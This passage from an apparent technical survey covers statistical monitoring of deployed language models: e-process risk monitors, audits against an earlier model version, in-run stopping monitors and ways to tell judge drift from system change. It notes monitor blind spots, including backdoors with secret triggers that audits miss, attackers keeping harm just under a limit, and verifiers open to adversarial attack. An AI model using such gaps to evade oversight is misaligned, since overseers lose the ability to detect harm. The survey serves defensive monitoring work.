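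### Fewer labels for the running risk

Labels are the main cost of running any of these monitors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by using prediction-powered estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's scheme. In the experiments, each time step had one human-labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model labelled all 16, and the human label was used to correct the average loss estimated from the model's labels. The limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds however inaccurate the second model is. Earlier monitors that used no human labels had to make assumptions about the second model's errors.

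The new monitor raised alarms a little earlier than the version that used only human labels. In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 onwards. The running risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the version with only human labels did so at about step 530. On images with gradually increasing noise, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600, and the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for the other version.

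The alarm came earlier with a better labelling model, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures are for a version that learns from recent data how much weight to give the labelling model. With a fixed full weight, the averages were steps 461 and 528.

Better labels can't remove the two sources of the remaining delay. The target is still the running average, which dilutes any change. A corrected estimate can also range from −1 to 2 when the second model has full weight, so the confidence sequence has to allow for a range three times as wide. Zhang and colleagues also permitted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At the usual 5%, all the alarms would have come later.

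A team that wants to detect sudden changes could use Csillag and colleagues' method to put the corrected scores into an e-detector instead.

### Auditing a model against its earlier self

In some cases the team, or a regulator, still has access to the version that passed its safety evaluation. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to that version and to the current one. A scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b and b′ are the two scores, the auditor multiplies wealth by

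(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where ε is the tolerance and φ is a small neural network trained on earlier batches to tell the two versions apart. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the versions as the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could find. If that distance is at most ε, the expected numerator is at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the multiplier is an e-value.

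The network can detect differences that an average would miss. If the current version gives more answers that are very toxic and more that are not toxic at all, the mean toxicity may stay the same, but the network can learn to bet on both extremes.

Richter and colleagues experimented on models that are now old, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned away its safety training and saved ten checkpoints along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons between the original and itself.

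They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on tasks that were mostly unrelated to toxicity. The most toxic of these models was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

The audit compares two fixed models, so a long record of good behaviour can't dilute the result. But each new audit needs its own error allowance, and it covers only the behaviour that the prompts bring out. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. A few hundred ordinary prompts are unlikely to include the trigger.

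### Monitors inside a single run

All of these methods use many outputs to assess a model. A different kind of monitor is used to decide whether to stop a single conversation or an agent's attempt at a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) starts from a *verifier*, a grader that scores the agent's progress after every step. The null hypothesis is that this run will succeed.

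1. The team collects past runs, with their verifier scores and final results.
2. On part of this data, it trains a simple classifier for each step to estimate how much more probable the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. If this ratio were exact, it would be an e-process and the team could use the threshold 1/alpha.
3. The ratio is only an estimate, so the team sets the threshold from data instead. It takes the remaining successful runs, records the highest ratio that each one ever reached, and picks a threshold that few of them exceeded.
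4. It stops a new run as soon as its ratio passes the threshold.

The third step accounts for repeated looks because a run's highest ratio covers every point at which the monitor could have stopped it. With Sadhuka and colleagues' settings, the team needs at least 116 past successful runs for this step to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run.

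On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, Sadhuka and colleagues permitted a false-alarm rate of 40%. Their monitor stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Stopping whenever the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones. On a set of maths problems, early stopping cut token use by 16% but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%. That may be a good trade for a team short of computing power, but stopping nearly a third of successful runs would be hard to justify if each one were for a customer.

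*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the ratio is needed. Its monitor stops a run the first time the raw verifier score falls below a single threshold, also set from labelled past runs. On maths problems, it detected about as many wrong answers as the stricter form of E-valuator, but earlier, about halfway through the solution. Each method did better on one of the two sets of harmful conversations.

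Sadhuka and colleagues had tried a similar threshold, which caught only 36% of failures on HotpotQA. The difference in verifiers may explain this. Schirmer and colleagues used verifiers that give finely graded probabilities, while in the HotpotQA test a language model wrote its probability of success as text, and such answers tend to cluster on a few round numbers. The threshold stopped only 12% of successful runs although 40% were permitted, perhaps because the next possible threshold would have stopped more than 40%.

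The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice between the two methods. With a verifier trained to spot harmful text word by word, Schirmer and colleagues' monitors caught almost every harmful response. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, the monitors caught fewer than 80% of the successful attacks in a set of red-teaming conversations. Replacing a dedicated maths verifier with the model's own word probabilities, which require no extra computation, reduced detection from over 90% to about 50% at a permitted false-alarm rate of 30%.

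### A guarantee about many runs is not a guarantee about one

With E-valuator, a 5% false-alarm rate means that the monitor stops at most about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, if new runs resemble past ones. It doesn't mean that a stopped run had a 95% chance of failing, because when nearly all runs succeed, most of the stopped ones may be runs that would have succeeded, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tested models.

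In Podkopaev and Ramdas's scheme, the same 5% is instead the chance of even one false alarm over the whole life of the system. The monitor can show that the harm rate has risen, but it can't identify which conversation to stop. Even when the harm rate is safely below 1%, individual users can still be harmed.

A team can use both kinds together. The monitor inside each run stops runs that look bad, and an e-detector tracks the rate of harmful runs in a random sample of those it didn't stop. If that rate rises, the verifier may be missing a new kind of failure. A second e-detector can track false alarms among successful runs, because the calibrated threshold stops being reliable when the tasks change.

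### Late and missing labels

If human labels take three days, an alarm based on them comes at least three days after the change. The team can run a second, faster detector on a judge's scores, with its own threshold, and treat its alarms as provisional. The judge itself may have changed, which the next section covers.

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive in delayed batches. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the team chooses which outputs to label without knowing the results and enters them in an order that doesn't depend on the labels. Labels that never arrive are harder to handle, because reviewers may skip the outputs that are hardest to judge. When deciding whether to raise an alarm, the team can count every missing label as harmless, since this can only lower the measured harm rate and so can't cause a false alarm. To claim that the model is safe, the team has to count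 them all as harmful. If 2% of the labels are missing, this adds two percentage points to the measured harm rate, so the team can't verify a limit of 1.5%.

### Outputs that depend on each other

One user who finds a successful attack may repeat it dozens of times. In the example, each harmful output doubles the detector's value, so 16 in a row take it from zero past 100,000. The e-detector doesn't assume that outputs are independent, and this alarm is correct under its null hypothesis, because after the first few successes the next output is likely to be harmful. But the team may have wanted an alarm for changes across the whole user base rather than for one user's repeated attack.

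A team can treat each user or conversation as the unit, for instance by grading one random output per user per day. It can also wait until the day is over and grade a random sample of that day's outputs. Dependence between the outputs then doesn't matter, as with a fixed benchmark. If the team samples 1,000 of a million outputs, a user who sent 50 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample.

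### Harms too rare to count

Suppose one output in 100,000 is normally catastrophic. If the rate rises tenfold, a team still expects to find only one catastrophic output in every 10,000 it grades. Severity weights don't help, because a single huge weight makes the interval very wide.

For harms like this, one confirmed case should start an investigation, regardless of the detector's value. Statistics can help with less severe levels, where cases are more common. If an agent that leaks data usually attempts a forbidden action first, the team can track those attempts, including the many that a control blocks. It can also send suspicious outputs to reviewers with a higher, known probability and weight the results accordingly. Neither approach would reveal a severe harm that has no milder form and that no classifier flags.

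### Traffic that reacts to the monitor

Attackers may notice what gets blocked and change their prompts. An e-detector's limit on false alarms still holds in this case, since Shin and colleagues allow an adversary to watch all the data and choose when the change happens and what follows it. But their results on how quickly the detector responds assume that the data after the change are independent of the data before it. An attacker who knows the limit on the harm rate could keep the rate just below it indefinitely.

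After the model has produced its outputs, the team should choose at random which ones to grade and keep the choice secret. If attackers can tell which conversations reviewers will see, they will behave well in those.

Monitors inside a run are more vulnerable, because they assume that new runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. Schirmer and colleagues list the verifier's weakness to adversarial attack as one of their method's limitations. When such a monitor stops a run, the team also can't learn whether that run would have succeeded. To measure false alarms, the team can let a small random share of the runs it flags continue in an isolated environment where they can do no damage.

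### A tolerance chosen after seeing the data

If the team sets its limit only after the running harm rate has reached 1.4%, it could choose 1.3% to justify withdrawing the model or 2% to justify keeping it deployed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas require the team to fix the tolerance in advance, but their two bounds also show, without any tolerance, that with probability at least 95% the running risk has exceeded the original risk by at least L − U at every time so far. If the team publishes L − U, readers can compare it with their own tolerance, no matter when they choose that tolerance.

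An e-detector is built for one limit, so a team that may consider several should run one for each from the start. As with any betting test, the team can keep its old detector if it later tightens the limit, but not if it loosens the limit.

Richter and colleagues suggest a way to choose a tolerance when no value is an obvious choice. For toxicity, they measured how far the original model's scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, and let the new model's scores differ from the original's by the same distance. For translation, they used the difference in scores between plain prompts and prompts with worked examples. Both choices tie the tolerance to a change the team already accepts. But each distance is an estimate, so the team should measure it on data that it won't use in the audit and leave some margin for error.

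## When an alarm sounds, has the system changed or the judge?

If a judge's scores for a chatbot fall, either the chatbot's answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. A monitor that treats the judge's scores as correct can't distinguish the two. *Judge drift* usually means a change in how the judge scores the same material. Many teams use a judge through another company's *API* (an interface that lets one program call another), and the company can change the model behind it without telling anyone.

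Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it makes changes regularly.

The team itself can also cause judge drift. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* warns that people often treat prompt edits as harmless tidying, even though changing the judge's prompt can change an evaluation's conclusions.

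### Outputs that never change

In the preprint *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes a way to tell whether the system or the judge has changed. A team using this method keeps a fixed set of human-scored outputs, called *anchors*, and has the current judge rescore them throughout monitoring.

1. Before monitoring starts, the judge scores all the anchors. The team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
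2. During monitoring, the team regularly picks an anchor at random, for example after every fifth new output, and has the current judge score it again.
3. The team bets that the gap has changed. If q is the original average gap and g is the gap on the rescored anchor, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, one game multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(q − g) and makes money if the judge has become stricter. Another uses 1 + λ(g − q) and makes money if the judge has become more lenient.
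4. A separate main monitor watches the scores of new outputs and raises an alarm if they fall.

A judge that has always scored 0.1 higher than people doesn't set off the anchor alarm, because the original gap already includes that difference. The team plays ten games, one for each direction of each of the five scoring criteria. Li allows a 10% chance of ever raising a false anchor alarm, so wealth in one of the games has to reach 10/0.1 = 100 before the alarm sounds.

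The anchors are old outputs with fixed human scores, and the team picks them without looking at new traffic, so only a change in the judge can move the anchor scores. If the chatbot gets worse and the judge stays the same, the anchor process still has at most a 10% chance of ever raising an alarm.

A change in the judge, however, affects both processes, because the same judge scores the new outputs. The main alarm alone is therefore ambiguous, and Li's rule waits to see what the anchors do:

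- "None" means that neither process has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor alarm came before the main alarm, or no more than W outputs after it.
- "System" means that the main alarm came and the anchors raised none within the next W outputs.

The waiting period W is called the *guard window*. If the judge becomes stricter, the rule wrongly attributes the change to the chatbot only when the main alarm comes more than W outputs before the anchor alarm. More anchor rescoring and a longer guard window both make this mistake less likely. Scoring more new outputs makes it more likely, because the main alarm then comes sooner.

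The method has at most a 10% chance of blaming the judge for a change in the chatbot, but no fixed limit on the chance of blaming the chatbot for a change in the judge. In the paper's conclusion, Li claims a guarantee against the second mistake, but the proofs don't support that claim, and some of the experiments contradict it.

### A main monitor for each topic

Li's main monitor uses prediction-powered e-values, with a strong judge in place of human labellers. A cheap judge scores all the new outputs, and the strong judge, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random share of them. The team runs a separate game for each combination of topic and scoring criterion. Six topics and five criteria make 30 games, so with a 10% error allowance the threshold is 300.

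Li simulated a decline in only the helpfulness of creative writing, with the strong judge scoring 20% of outputs. When the decline was severe, the per-topic monitor missed it in 12% of cases, compared with 68% for a monitor that pooled the topics. When the decline was milder, the per-topic monitor missed it in half of cases and the pooled monitor missed it in all of them. Li created the severe decline by repeating a single output and the milder one by drawing repeatedly from 21 low-rated outputs, so real declines may be harder or easier to detect.

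The cheap judge alone missed almost every decline, but Li had deliberately chosen outputs that this judge overrated. How well the monitor detects declines also depends on which scores fall. Even when 30% of outputs went to the strong judge, the monitor detected almost no declines in scores for verbosity, complexity or maths answers.

### What happened when the judge changed

Li tested the full method on 1,498 items each from HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Li ran each test with 60 random seeds, replaying a stream of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. The strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 30% of new items and rescored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. In total, this cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every new item.

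When Li replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, with a median delay of 498 items, and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, with a median delay of 555. Li calls this a silent version change, but the replacement is also a smaller model. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new items, the method detected 4 of 60 changes on each dataset.

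The rule never identified the system as the cause in these tests, but this is weak evidence that it can tell the two causes apart. The new judge was more lenient on most criteria, so it was unlikely to set off the main monitor, which detects only falling scores. A more lenient judge could also hide a real decline in the chatbot, and then only the anchors would show that something was wrong.

For a better test, Li kept the same judge model but made it stricter, telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most HelpSteer2 scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and TL;DR scores by 0.10 to 0.23. The table shows how many runs the rule wrongly attributed to a change in the system.

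| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 items | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 items | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the longest window, the rule gave the intended answer in 110 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and all 120 on TL;DR. The anchors did better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered scores more there. They detected the change after a median of 205 items, compared with 370 on HelpSteer2.

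In half of these 240 runs, the chatbot also got worse at the same time. Under Li's rule, "judge" is still the correct answer in that case, because the main monitor's scores are no longer reliable. A team that reads "judge" as "the chatbot is fine" would miss a real decline in all 60 of those runs on TL;DR. If the team has saved outputs from before the change, it can have the new judge score both the old and the recent ones, so that any remaining difference can't come from the change of judge.

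When there were too few anchors, their scores often revealed a change in the judge too late, and the rule blamed the system instead. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 new items, the rule blamed the system for 48 of 60 judge changes on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, it did so for none of the 60 on HelpSteer2 and 5 of 60 on TL;DR.

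Improving only the main monitor also made attribution worse. In one set of HelpSteer2 tests, the share of judge changes blamed on the system rose from 7% to 33% when the strong judge scored 30% of new items instead of 10%. A team that scores more new outputs should therefore also rescore more anchors or accept a longer wait.

When only the chatbot changed, the rule correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs. It wrongly returned "judge" in two runs on each dataset and missed the change in the rest. On HelpSteer2, the main alarm typically came about 585 items after the chatbot got worse, so with a guard window of 300, a team would learn the cause nearly 900 items after the decline. The team can start investigating at the first alarm, but it shouldn't conclude that the chatbot is the cause until the guard window ends.

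### How ordinary change detectors performed

Li also ran two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every rescoring without correction. The second was Page–Hinkley, a detector from the 1950s that adds up departures from the average until they pass a threshold. Li set this threshold using 60 streams in which nothing changed, aiming for false alarms in 10% of streams. Each cell below gives the result for HelpSteer2, then TL;DR.

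| Method | False alarms with no change | New model detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

The z-test seemed fast, but 16 of its 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came before the judge had changed. (Li apparently doesn't count such early alarms as detections, which would explain why the e-process has a detection rate of 97% here but 60 of 60 above.) Page–Hinkley controlled false alarms but missed most of the small changes, though it might do better with different settings. This comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the uncorrected z-test than against classical detectors in general.

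### A judge that gives different scores on different days

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the team knows the unchanged judge's exact average gap. Li's experiments met this assumption because they replayed stored scores. But a hosted model can give different results for identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues found that even its internal probabilities fluctuate, partly because the computation depends on which other requests the server is handling.

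Suppose the judge's score for the same anchor varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. After one pass over 200 anchors, the original average is off by about 0.007. This error will eventually cause the anchor games to signal a change in the judge even if the judge hasn't changed. If the gaps between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, a well-chosen bet would raise a false alarm after roughly 7,400 rescorings, or 37,000 new outputs. Li's streams had 240 rescorings each, far too few to show the problem.

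The team can avoid it by comparing each anchor's new score with an earlier score of the same anchor, using each earlier score only once. If the judge hasn't changed and scores each request independently, either score is equally likely to be higher, so a bet on the difference is exactly fair, however noisy the judge is. To have enough earlier scores, the team can ask the judge to score every anchor several times before monitoring starts.

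This version needs no human labels. They don't affect the average change in Li's version either, because the same human score is subtracted before and after. They become useful after an alarm, when they show whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

### Judge changes that the anchors can miss

Li's anchor games pool all topics. If a judge becomes stricter on only one of six equally common topics, the average shift is a sixth as large as if it had become stricter on all of them. The growth rate of wealth depends roughly on the square of the shift, so detection takes about 36 times as many rescorings. Separate games for each topic reduce that to about eight times as many, but a change that affects every topic could then also take up to eight times as long to detect. If the anchors don't include the affected topic, no betting strategy can detect the change.

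The average can also hide a change that raises some scores and lowers others. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Gemma judge was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but the average difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

With Mistral, the average score did move, but the more serious fault was that the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different explanation for each. Of the proposals in the old version's top 30%, 59% fell out of the new version's top 30%. An anchor alarm would show that this judge had changed, but not that its scores had become almost useless.

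Zhang and Yang therefore recommend about 200 calls on anchors before a new judge goes into use, with three checks in order:

- If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good work from flawed work, don't use it.
- If the ranking has changed by more than it does when the same judge scores everything twice, rescore the old material or keep the old judge.
- If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

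The researchers set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the exact numbers need more testing. Two later comparisons of hosted judges produced plausible diagnoses.

The choice of anchors also matters. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.11 on a wider set of proposals. In the later test of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider set. Zhang and Yang included deliberately clean and flawed examples among their anchors. Such examples help show whether a judge can still tell good from bad, but a team that wants to know how much its dashboard scores will change should draw its anchors at random from its own traffic.

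### When human standards change

Human scores can become outdated too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena in which people compared two unchanged models without knowing their names. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes in which people called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. For 14 pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

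The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the kind of prompt. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024, so people raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their minds about which answer was better.

Old human scores stay the same throughout, so they don't cause false anchor alarms, but they can lead a team to misread a real one. If a provider updates a judge to match people's current, higher standards, the judge's scores on the anchors will move away from the old human scores, even though it may now agree better with what people think.

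The opposite problem is harder to notice. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a *fixed* judge agrees less with people because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. The judge still gives the anchors the same scores, so the anchor process raises no alarm. The main monitor may not raise one either, because it treats the strong judge's scores as correct. Only new human labels on current traffic can reveal this drift.

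Those labels need their own check, because the reviewers may have become stricter. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's general shift from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average upward trend across models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A team can do something similar by mixing old outputs into its reviewers' queue. If reviewers now score the old outputs lower than before, part of the fall in the new scores comes from the reviewers.

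### Detecting a changed model without scoring anything

No independent replication of Li's attribution method seems to have appeared. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for studying agents that adapt to their evaluators, cites it only in passing. Zhang and Yang also cite it, but they study how judges differ between versions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examines a related problem with eight judges and four datasets. These papers support the concern about changing judges, but none of them tests whether Li's rule assigns alarms correctly.

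Other methods test for a change in the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", record the probabilities the model assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply, and compare the averages from two periods. In laboratory tests, this could detect changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities.

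*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for detecting changes in a model from its ordinary output alone. The method first searches for inputs on which the model is almost evenly divided between two replies, because a tiny change to the model can switch its reply from one to the other. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest output-only method.

Neither method shows whether the judge has become stricter, and a change in the provider's hardware or software can also trigger either one. They work better as an early warning. When either detects a change, the team can have the judge rescore all 200 anchors at once instead of waiting for 1,000 new outputs. The team should still rescore some anchors on a regular schedule, since a check that sends only "x" can't detect an edit to the team's own scoring prompt.

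A team can also prevent most unannounced changes by running an open-weight judge on its own machines and keeping the weights, software and prompt fixed. The team then has to decide when to replace the judge, and can score the anchors with both versions before switching.
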